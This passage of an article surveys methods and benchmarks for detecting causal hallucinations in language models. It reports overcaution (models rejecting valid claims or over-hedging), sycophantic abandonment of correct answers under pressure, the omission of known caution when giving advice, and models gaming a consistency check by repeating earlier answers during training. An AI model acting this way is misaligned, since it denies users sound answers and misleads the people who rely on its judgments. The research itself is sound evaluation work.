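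### Returning a verdict

For our paragraph, the results are:

| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the medication recovered less often than the others | 58% against 72% | Supported |
| If every patient took it, about 58% would recover | 70% | Contradicted |
| A severely ill patient took it and recovered | 200 such records | Supported |
| That patient would probably have stayed ill without it | Between 20% and 100% | Undetermined |
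| It may cause nausea | None | Out of scope |

The paragraph contains one hallucination on the strict reading and a second on the broad reading, which also counts presenting the patient's chance of staying ill as known to be over 50%.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a language model to compare each claim with a reference answer and retrieved documents, then label it as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. The "unverifiable" label, like Liu and colleagues' "unknown", would cover both undetermined and out-of-scope claims.

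A text can also be checked against a set of equivalent graphs. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on Corr2Cause, where each question lists correlations and independencies and then makes a claim about the causal graph. The right answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every graph that fits the listed correlations and independencies.

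A CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph) summarises these graphs in one diagram. It has an arrow where an edge points the same way in every graph and a plain line where the direction varies. For the earlier survey about exercise, sleep and mood, the CPDAG is Exercise — Sleep — Mood, with no arrows. "Exercise affects mood" is true in only one of the three graphs that fit, so the answer is "no".

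Here "no" can mean that the claim is either contradicted or undetermined. A checker can tell which by testing the opposite claim. "Exercise does not affect mood" also gets a "no", so the original claim is undetermined. "Exercise and mood both affect sleep" is false in all three graphs, so its opposite gets a "yes" and the claim is contradicted.

Sun and colleagues have the language model write the CPDAG in a fixed format, then answer the question from it. They compared this with a single prompt that explains how to work out the graph. For Qwen3.5-27B, the F1 score for "yes" answers rose from 77.5 to 86.5 out of 100, averaged over three runs, although the gain varied from 4 to 13 points. When the model wrote its analysis as ordinary text before answering, it did worse than with the single prompt, so the extra step alone doesn't explain the improvement.

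The language model also used the graph it was given. When Sun and colleagues removed the question's list of correlations and supplied a different valid CPDAG that reversed the right answer, the model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases. Most of its remaining mistakes came from building the graph. In three runs on 128 questions, replacing its graphs with correct ones reduced the errors from 9 to 4, 15 to 5 and 18 to 4. The errors fell mainly because the model had sometimes produced no usable graph.

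This is encouraging for a checker that already has a reference graph, since it can skip the harder part. But the questions covered only graph structure, and Sun and colleagues have not shown that the method works for interventional or counterfactual queries.

### Causal relations in fact-checking

Rebboud and colleagues add causal relations to ordinary fact-checking, which compares a claim with written evidence. Their program identifies when one event causes, prevents, enables or is intended to cause another, then applies rules to check whether the claim and the evidence agree. For example, if a vaccine causes an immune response and the immune response prevents infection, the rules imply that the vaccine prevents infection.

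The program had an F1 score of 0.50 on 86 pairs of claims and evidence that the researchers had selected because the rules should apply to them. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 on the same pairs, though it may have seen similar examples in training. Rebboud and colleagues present the explanations as their program's main advantage, because they show which relations led to a verdict. The program cannot return "not enough evidence", so the researchers left out claims with that label.

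Its rules also differ from what an SCM implies. Under one rule, if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Suppose a pill raises the amount of a drug in the blood from one unit to two, and patients recover if they have at least one unit. The pill affects the amount in the blood, which affects recovery, but these patients would recover without the pill. Under another rule, the same event can't both cause and prevent an outcome. But in the earlier SCM with separate noise terms, the drug makes some severely ill patients recover and keeps others ill.

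Such rules may still help find claims that deserve a closer look. But we need probabilities as well as relations between events to refute the claim "if every patient took it, about 58% would recover".

### Checking without a reference model

Without a reference model, we can still check whether any SCM makes all of a text's claims true. For example, a text must contain a mistake if it says that 30% of all patients took a drug and recovered, but that only 20% would recover if everyone took it.

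In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead ask the language model further questions. The language model answers the original question, then a version with one change, and then a version that undoes the change. The last question should be the same as the first, so the two answers should match. Lin and colleagues call this double counterfactual consistency. The check requires no correct answers, apart from those in a few worked examples that show the language model the format.

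A language model can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose we ask what share of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and it answers 58%. We then ask what share would recover if no one took it, and it answers 72%. When we repeat the first question, it again answers 58%. The answers are consistent, but the language model has given the observed rates instead of the correct figures, which are 70% and 60%.

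Failing the test is more informative, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. But the first answer may still be correct. In some of the failures that Lin and colleagues examined, the language model had not properly undone the change, so its third answer was to a different question.

Lin and colleagues also used the test to improve answers, by having language models retry until the first and third answers matched. This took about four attempts on average. It helped most models on school mathematics problems with an added condition, one of the harder variants they tried. On questions about short programs with a counterfactual change, it helped the Llama models but made others worse. They also trained models to give matching answers, but had to stop the training early because a model can learn to repeat its first answer without working out the third. Asking the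 three questions separately reduces this risk but takes more computing time.

Other methods check an answer against a graph that the language model wrote. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), the language model fills in separate fields for its graph, query, method and result, and a program tests whether the answer follows from the graph. DoVerifier can also work this way, giving feedback on a formula without being given the correct one. After one round of feedback, the share of correct formulas from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73% to 93%, although He et al. note that some of the gain may come from just asking the model again.

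These checks catch mistakes in reasoning but not errors in the graph itself, such as the analyst's omission of severity. Self-consistency is therefore best used to find claims that need checking, or when no reference model is available.

### How errors accumulate

A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong verdict. Programs can test identifiability and compute answers exactly, at least for small models. The other five steps depend on interpretation: extracting the claim, assigning the level, matching the words, writing the query, and deciding whether the result fits wording such as "about" or "probably". As an illustration, suppose each of these is right 95% of the time and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance that all five are right is

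0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

so the checker would make at least one mistake on 23% of claims. The 95% is an assumption, and the results above suggest that reliability varies a lot between steps. Claim extraction did better than 95% in the test with 410 claims, while the people who audited the "what if" graphs rejected about a tenth of the arrows.

Some mistakes don't change the verdict. A checker that confuses levels 1 and 2 in a claim about a randomised trial, for example, still gets the same number. Mistakes may also be correlated, since a language model that misreads a sentence in the first step will probably misread it in the next.

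Even an accurate checker can raise many false alarms if few claims are wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that a text contains 1,000 claims and the reference model contradicts 5% of them. The checker flags 90% of the contradicted claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
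| Other claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or about 32%, are correct, but fewer than 1% of the claims that the checker does not flag are contradicted. The checker would therefore help choose which claims a person should read, but a developer who counted its flags would report a hallucination rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags more than catching the last few errors would. With a specificity of 99%, about 83% of the flags would be correct. If the checker instead caught every contradicted claim but its specificity stayed at 90%, about 34% of the flags would be correct.

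A second checker could also help. If both checkers had the original 90% figures and made independent mistakes, about 81% of the claims flagged by both would really be contradicted. Two language models' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because both models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Keeping the query and the calculation with each flag would therefore be useful. A reviewer who sees "P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.70, given as 0.58 in the text" can check the interpretation without repeating the whole procedure.

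## How often language models contradict a known causal model

Most tests of causal reasoning avoid the problems of extracting and interpreting claims by asking set questions with known answers. The resulting error rates show how often a language model gets those questions wrong, but not how often it makes false causal claims of its own accord. Only the last test in this table looks at claims that language models volunteer:

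| Test | Levels | What fixes the right answer | What the language model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds | Mostly 2 | The rules of a simulator | Answers short questions |
| CLadder | 1, 2 and 3 | An SCM | Answers yes or no |
| Annotated scenarios | 1, 2 and 3 | Human annotators | Judges a claim it is given |
| Lists of patients | 2 | Equal recovery rates with and without treatment | Rates a treatment from 0 to 100 |
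| Business scenarios | 2 | Evidence too weak to establish an effect | Writes an analysis or advice |

### Fires, floods and chess moves

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the unified definition of hallucination to three kinds of world: gridworlds (simple games on a board of tiles), chess positions, and logs of an AI agent working on a Linux computer. A program has access to the full state of each world, so it can mark answers automatically. Some questions only require reading what is on the board or remembering an earlier state. Others test whether the language model indicates when it lacks information. The causal questions in the gridworlds involve fires, floods and pressure plates. In one level, for example, the model must predict which tiles will still be passable at a later time.

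The table shows the share of wrong answers in May 2026:

| | Gridworld, all questions | Gridworld, causal | Chess, causal | Linux logs, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 20.1% | 50.0% | 10.4% (with extended thinking) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 47.4% | 34.0% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21.5% | 22.2% | 52.0% | 42.4% |

In the gridworlds, GPT-5.4-mini made four times as many errors as GPT-5.5 overall but slightly fewer on the causal questions, so general ability did little to reduce causal errors there. It helped much more in the other two worlds, where GPT-5.5 made almost no causal errors. A "causal hallucination rate" for GPT-5.5 would therefore mean little without the name of the world it was measured in.

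Extended thinking also had mixed effects. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's causal error rate in the gridworlds from 20.1% to 25.2%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a language model more chances to invent intermediate states. But in chess, GPT-5.5 got 43% of the causal questions wrong without thinking and 1% wrong with it. Written rules could raise the error rate even when they were correct. In one gridworld level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice board and 28.4% without one.

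Questions about the result of a chess move or a step in a gridworld are on level 2. The rules of these worlds serve as the structural equations, even though nobody wrote the worlds as SCMs. The questions test whether a language model can work out what the rules imply. They don't test whether it can distinguish an effect from a confounded association, because it gets a description of the world rather than records that a hidden common cause could have affected. A language model could do well on all of these questions and still answer 58% instead of 70% in the drug example.

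### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, a program released in 2023, tests confounding. It generates yes-or-no questions on all three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Each question describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities, and asks, for instance, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. The program calculates the answer from the graph and the probabilities. Guessing gives a score of about 50%.

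Early language models scored slightly above that, and recent reasoning models regularly exceed 90%. But *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the questions have shortcuts. Questions about an average effect often begin with the recovery rates with and without the treatment, and comparing the two almost always gives the right answer, regardless of the graph. In the drug example, using this shortcut would mean comparing 72% with 58% and concluding that the drug lowers recovery.

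To find out how far such patterns go, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the text, and it answered 87% of the questions correctly. They then removed parts of the questions before giving them to five leading language models:

- Without the causal graph, the background conditions or both, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.
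- Without some or all of the probabilities needed for the answer, the language models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because if comparing two numbers gives the right answer with or without the graph, a language model that reasons correctly will also lose little accuracy when the graph is missing. It may also guess a plausible graph from the variable names. The second result is harder to reconcile with sound reasoning, since nobody can calculate the answer without the missing numbers. GPT-5.2 was also sensitive to irrelevant words. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy from 100% to about 0% over repeated attempts.

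The leading models scored only 48.6% to 52.2% on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' CLadder scores do not generalise. The random forest scored 79.1%, so CounterBench seems to have surface patterns too. It is surprising that such capable models did no better than guessing, and the wording and answer key need checking before anyone concludes that the models cannot reason about counterfactuals.

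### Removing the familiar words

When Yu and Zhou replaced the names of CLadder's variables with placeholders, five small language models' average accuracy on interventional questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. The average for nine larger open-weight models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. The small models' accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 points on questions about smoking, but rose on some less familiar subjects. This pattern suggests that the models were relying partly on what they had learned about vaccines and smoking in training. If a question described an imaginary world in which smoking protects against cancer, an answer based on that training would contradict the SCM.

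Accuracy on associational questions didn't fall, and Yu and Zhou argue that this rules out a general increase in difficulty. But the small models had scored only 50.8% on these questions with the original words, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Some of the altered questions are also hard to understand. "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" The language models also had to answer without reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points on the interventional questions. The tests included no closed models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

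### Judging other people's claims

*CausalT5k* tests language models with short scenarios instead of probabilities. Its 5,147 scenarios come from medicine, history, sport and other fields, and each includes a claim for the language model to judge. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder, so the language model should reject the claim that the ball improves their scores. Other scenarios describe sound evidence, such as a randomised trial, and the language model should accept the claim. *CausalT5k* sorts its scenarios into Pearl's three levels, but some it places on level 1 ask whether an association is causal, which is a level 2 question.

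Utility is the share of valid claims that a language model accepts, and safety is the share of invalid claims that it rejects. On 100 of the level 1 cases, GPT-5.2 had a utility of 90% and a safety of 100%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was overcautious, with a safety of 96% but a utility of only 40%. Average accuracy would hide the gap between its two scores, and a test with only invalid claims would make it look excellent.

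On level 3, a language model can assert too much by answering "valid" or "invalid" when the right answer is "conditional" (not settled by the scenario), or too little by answering "conditional" when the claim is valid or invalid. Calling a contradicted claim "conditional" is also a false statement about the evidence. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* reports that, on a subset of 454 cases called CausalT3, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%.

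However, the size of this effect is uncertain. The same paper classifies 15% of GPT-5.2's level 3 answers as over-hedged and 59.5% as correct. If 92% of the answers were "conditional" and 15% were wrongly conditional, at least 77% should have been correct. The figures may come from different sets of cases.

### Rung collapse

Chang measured rung collapse (reasoning at too low a level) on 1,360 level 2 scenarios from the same collection. In each scenario, an association seems to support a causal claim, but the right answer is "no". GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%.

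A program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score of 0% on this test. The best result came from a Claude Sonnet model, which Chang identifies as version 4.5 with a rate of 0.9%, while *CausalT5k* identifies it as version 3.5 with a rate of 1.5%. A general reluctance to accept causal claims may explain part of this result, since Claude Sonnet accepted only 60% of valid claims in the level 1 test.

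The labels are another source of uncertainty. In the final round of checks on the full collection, agreement on the right answer was 94%, so disputed labels could account for much of an error rate as low as 3.7%. All six language models that Chang tested failed the same six scenarios, and he marked the labels of three of these for review. In one of the other three, the models accepted that printing money caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s. Their historical accounts were accurate, but the label is "no" because the scenario doesn't rule out survivorship bias, the error of looking only at cases that lasted. The claim may still be true even if the scenario doesn't establish it. As in Corr2Cause, a "no" can therefore mean that the claim is either contradicted or undetermined, so 3.7% is not a rate of hallucination on the strict reading.

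Chang also tried to correct GPT-5.2's mistakes with feedback. Asking "Are you sure?" corrected 24.5% of them, and naming the flaw, such as selection bias, corrected 77.6%. These percentages are imprecise because GPT-5.2 had made only about 50 mistakes. The named flaws came from the test's own answer key, so the result shows that GPT-5.2 can use a correct objection but doesn't show that it can find the flaw without being told.

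The experiment was a partial test of a method called epistemic regret minimisation. Ordinary training rewards a good result even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. Chang's method adds a penalty for wrong predictions about actions:

epistemic regret = Σ_y P̂(y | do(x)) × log [P̂(y | do(x)) ÷ P(y | do(x))]

Here P̂ is the system's prediction and P is what happens when it acts. If a system predicts that 58% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and a trial shows 70%, its epistemic regret is about 0.03 (using natural logarithms). A correct prediction has zero regret. The penalty for a wrong prediction applies even if the system recommended the right treatment. The experiment with GPT-5.2 used only written feedback, without actions or training.

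Challenging a model can also make it abandon correct answers. *CausalT5k* pressed models to reconsider their first answers in 304 level 2 cases. GPT-5.2 gave up 12.7% of its correct answers and GPT-4 Turbo 37.9%, which reduced GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 98.0% to 61.5%. In a test of 1,000 cases, five older language models detected the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they named it and still failed to give the right answer. A checker therefore shouldn't treat the word "confounding" in a text as a sign that its conclusion is sound.

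### Treatments with no visible benefit

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models see an effect where the data show none. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients, in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. For example, 40% of patients might recover with a pill and 40% without it. The language models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was 0.

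| | Median rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 20.5% |

Prior knowledge doesn't explain the high ratings, because the models rated invented treatments for invented diseases slightly higher than real drugs. The scale might explain some of the high ratings. Carro and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100 but also defined 0, and they note that language models may avoid extreme values. They didn't compare the models with human participants, and all three models are now old.

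Equal recovery rates also do not prove that a treatment has no effect. In the earlier model B, for example, the patients it would help never take it. Unless the reference model rules out confounding, the claim that the treatment works is undetermined rather than contradicted. Nothing in the lists supports the high ratings, so they are still unjustified, but they count as hallucinations only on the broad reading.

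### Does causal training reduce factual hallucination?

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, trained four small language models to write a causal graph, reason from it step by step, and then answer, a method they call CDCR-SFT. The 25,368 training examples came from CLadder questions, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the graphs and reasoning. On CLadder questions kept out of training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.33%, compared with 72.88% for the best prompting method without this training.

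Li and colleagues separated the training and test questions by graph and story, which prevents simple memorisation, but a language model could still learn how CLadder's questions are written. When Clarke and colleagues trained four small language models on 16,000 CLadder questions and answers alone, all four scored above 94%. A score of 95.33% is therefore weak evidence that the graphs matter. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.25% after training on questions and answers alone, so the graphs and reasoning may help it learn from fewer examples.

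The claim about hallucination rests on HaluEval, a test with pairs of factual and hallucinated texts. Li and colleagues used 1,500 pairs from dialogues, question answering and summaries:

| HaluEval accuracy | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained with graphs and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 45.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.3% | 43.7% | 48.5% |
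| Baichuan2-7B | 47.0% | 42.1% | 50.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% | 49.1% | 51.7% |

The paper reports a 10% improvement, but the gain depends on the model and the prompting method it is compared with. Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.5 percentage points over one prompting method and 3.2 over the best one. The DeepSeek model gained 0.2 points over the best method.

All these scores are also close to 50%, the score expected from guessing if each text is either factual or hallucinated. With about 1,500 answers, chance could easily move a score by 2.5 points, so only Llama-3.1-8B clearly did better than guessing after the training. Giving the same answer every time would also score 50%, so some of the lower scores may reflect answers in an unusable format, and part of the gain could come from learning to give a clear answer.

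HaluEval measures whether a language model can recognise hallucinations in texts it is given, not how many it produces. A better test would count invented citations or wrong birthdays in the model's own answers before and after the training. There is little reason to expect a large change, because knowing how to adjust for a confounder does not supply a missing date. The training could still reduce errors that come from faulty reasoning, but the HaluEval results don't show that it reduces factual hallucination.

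### From test scores to ordinary use

Designers of causal tests deliberately choose difficult cases. *CausalT5k* describes its set of 1,360 scenarios as a way to stress one weakness, not to estimate average performance. Suppose that one in ten of the causal claims people ask about is a trap of this kind and the rest are valid. A language model that accepts 3.7% of the traps would then wrongly accept about 0.4% of all the claims. If it also rejected 10% of the valid claims, it would wrongly reject another 9% of the total. The overall error rate depends heavily on the mix of questions, which none of these tests measures.

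A set question can also make a language model more careful than it would otherwise be. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* reports a direct comparison from June 2026, using six business scenarios with weak evidence. In one, companies that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but the size and industry of the companies could explain the difference. Half of the prompts asked for an academic examination of cause and effect. The other half asked for management advice based on the same data. The table shows how often the answers named a specific reason for doubt, such as a confounder:

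| | Academic question | Request for advice | Advice, after a prompt to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The prompt to reconsider mentioned causal relationships but no particular flaw. The language models could therefore find the problem without being told what it was, but they usually left it out when asked for a recommendation. Most of the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which a company asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the requests assumed some course of action, and only one of 200 answers was cautious.

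These percentages are not hallucination rates, because an answer can recommend AI without claiming that AI lowered anybody's costs, and the scoring grouped confident causal claims with answers that contained only a vague reservation. The study also used only six scenarios, all about AI in organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the 480 answers. The author checked 50 of them, all advice from that same model, and agreed with 90% of the scores.

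Even so, the comparison shows why a high score on set questions can't replace a measurement of volunteered claims. The same language models scored nearly perfectly on questions about causation and poorly on questions about what to do. Wang and colleagues also used free-text answers, to "what if" questions, and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best among the language models they tested, though far from perfectly. But the score used in that study doesn't show whether the causal links in an answer are real.

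The tests show that language models contradict known causal models under some conditions, and that the rate can range from about 1% to 50% among language models released within months of one another. The tests do not measure what share of the causal claims in ordinary conversations is false. To estimate that, researchers would have to sample the causal claims that language models make to real users and check them against reference models that cover the same subjects.
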